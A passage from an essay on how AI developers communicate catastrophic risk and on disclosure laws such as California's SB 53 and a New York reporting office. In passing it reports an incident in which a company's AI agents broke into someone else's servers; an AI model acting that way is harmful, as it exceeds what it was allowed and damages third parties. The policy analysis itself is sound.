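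Candid communication would give people a sense of proportion. It would include rates as well as percentages, distinguish clearly between present and future models, and advise people on what to do. Short, plain cards have helped readers make decisions about ordinary uses of AI. It is less clear that they would help with a small chance of an enormous disaster, which people find hard to think about in any format. Advice on such a risk would also be limited, because a person can keep a second log for an office agent but can do very little about human extinction except vote and write to a legislator. Newspapers will also often print a risk estimate without the conditions attached to it.

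### The penalty for going first

Even a company that accepted all of this might hesitate to act alone. Another reader of Barnett's post imagined OpenAI announcing a 10% chance that its AGI would kill over a billion people, while Meta kept dismissing such fears as scaremongering. The reader expected OpenAI to lose a lot of customers, and regulators to target it first.

Someone else replied that Dario Amodei had already put the danger at around 25%, without significant losses for Anthropic. Later events support this, as investors still bought Anthropic's shares in November. But Amodei's warning is about AI in general, and a company probably loses more by admitting that its own agents broke into someone else's servers. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that California appeared to be singling the company out over a problem that every major developer has identified. California would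 answer that it sued over OpenAI's actions as well as its statements.

Companies could agree to publish at the same time, although some forms of cooperation between competitors might break antitrust law. A rule that binds all of them would be more reliable, and OpenAI now seems to agree. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company made that request in August, having previously opposed the law. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, quotes the company's wish that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI had a selfish reason to ask, because it had just disclosed an embarrassing incident and would benefit if its competitors had to disclose theirs, but that does not make strengthening the law a bad idea.

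The present rules are weak because each company writes the framework it has to obey. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of ignoring loss of control only because OpenAI had promised to assess it. A competitor with a vaguer framework would have had less to violate, so SB 53 can still penalise the company that commits to the most.

Legislators could fix this by requiring every large developer to answer the same questions about every new model, including how uncertain the developer is and whether its own staff disagree. Companies might then answer with standard phrases that tell readers as little as most model cards on Hugging Face do, so someone would have to read the answers and send back the uninformative ones. New York's new office could do this, since it can demand additional reports, but it has no track record yet because the law does not take effect until January.
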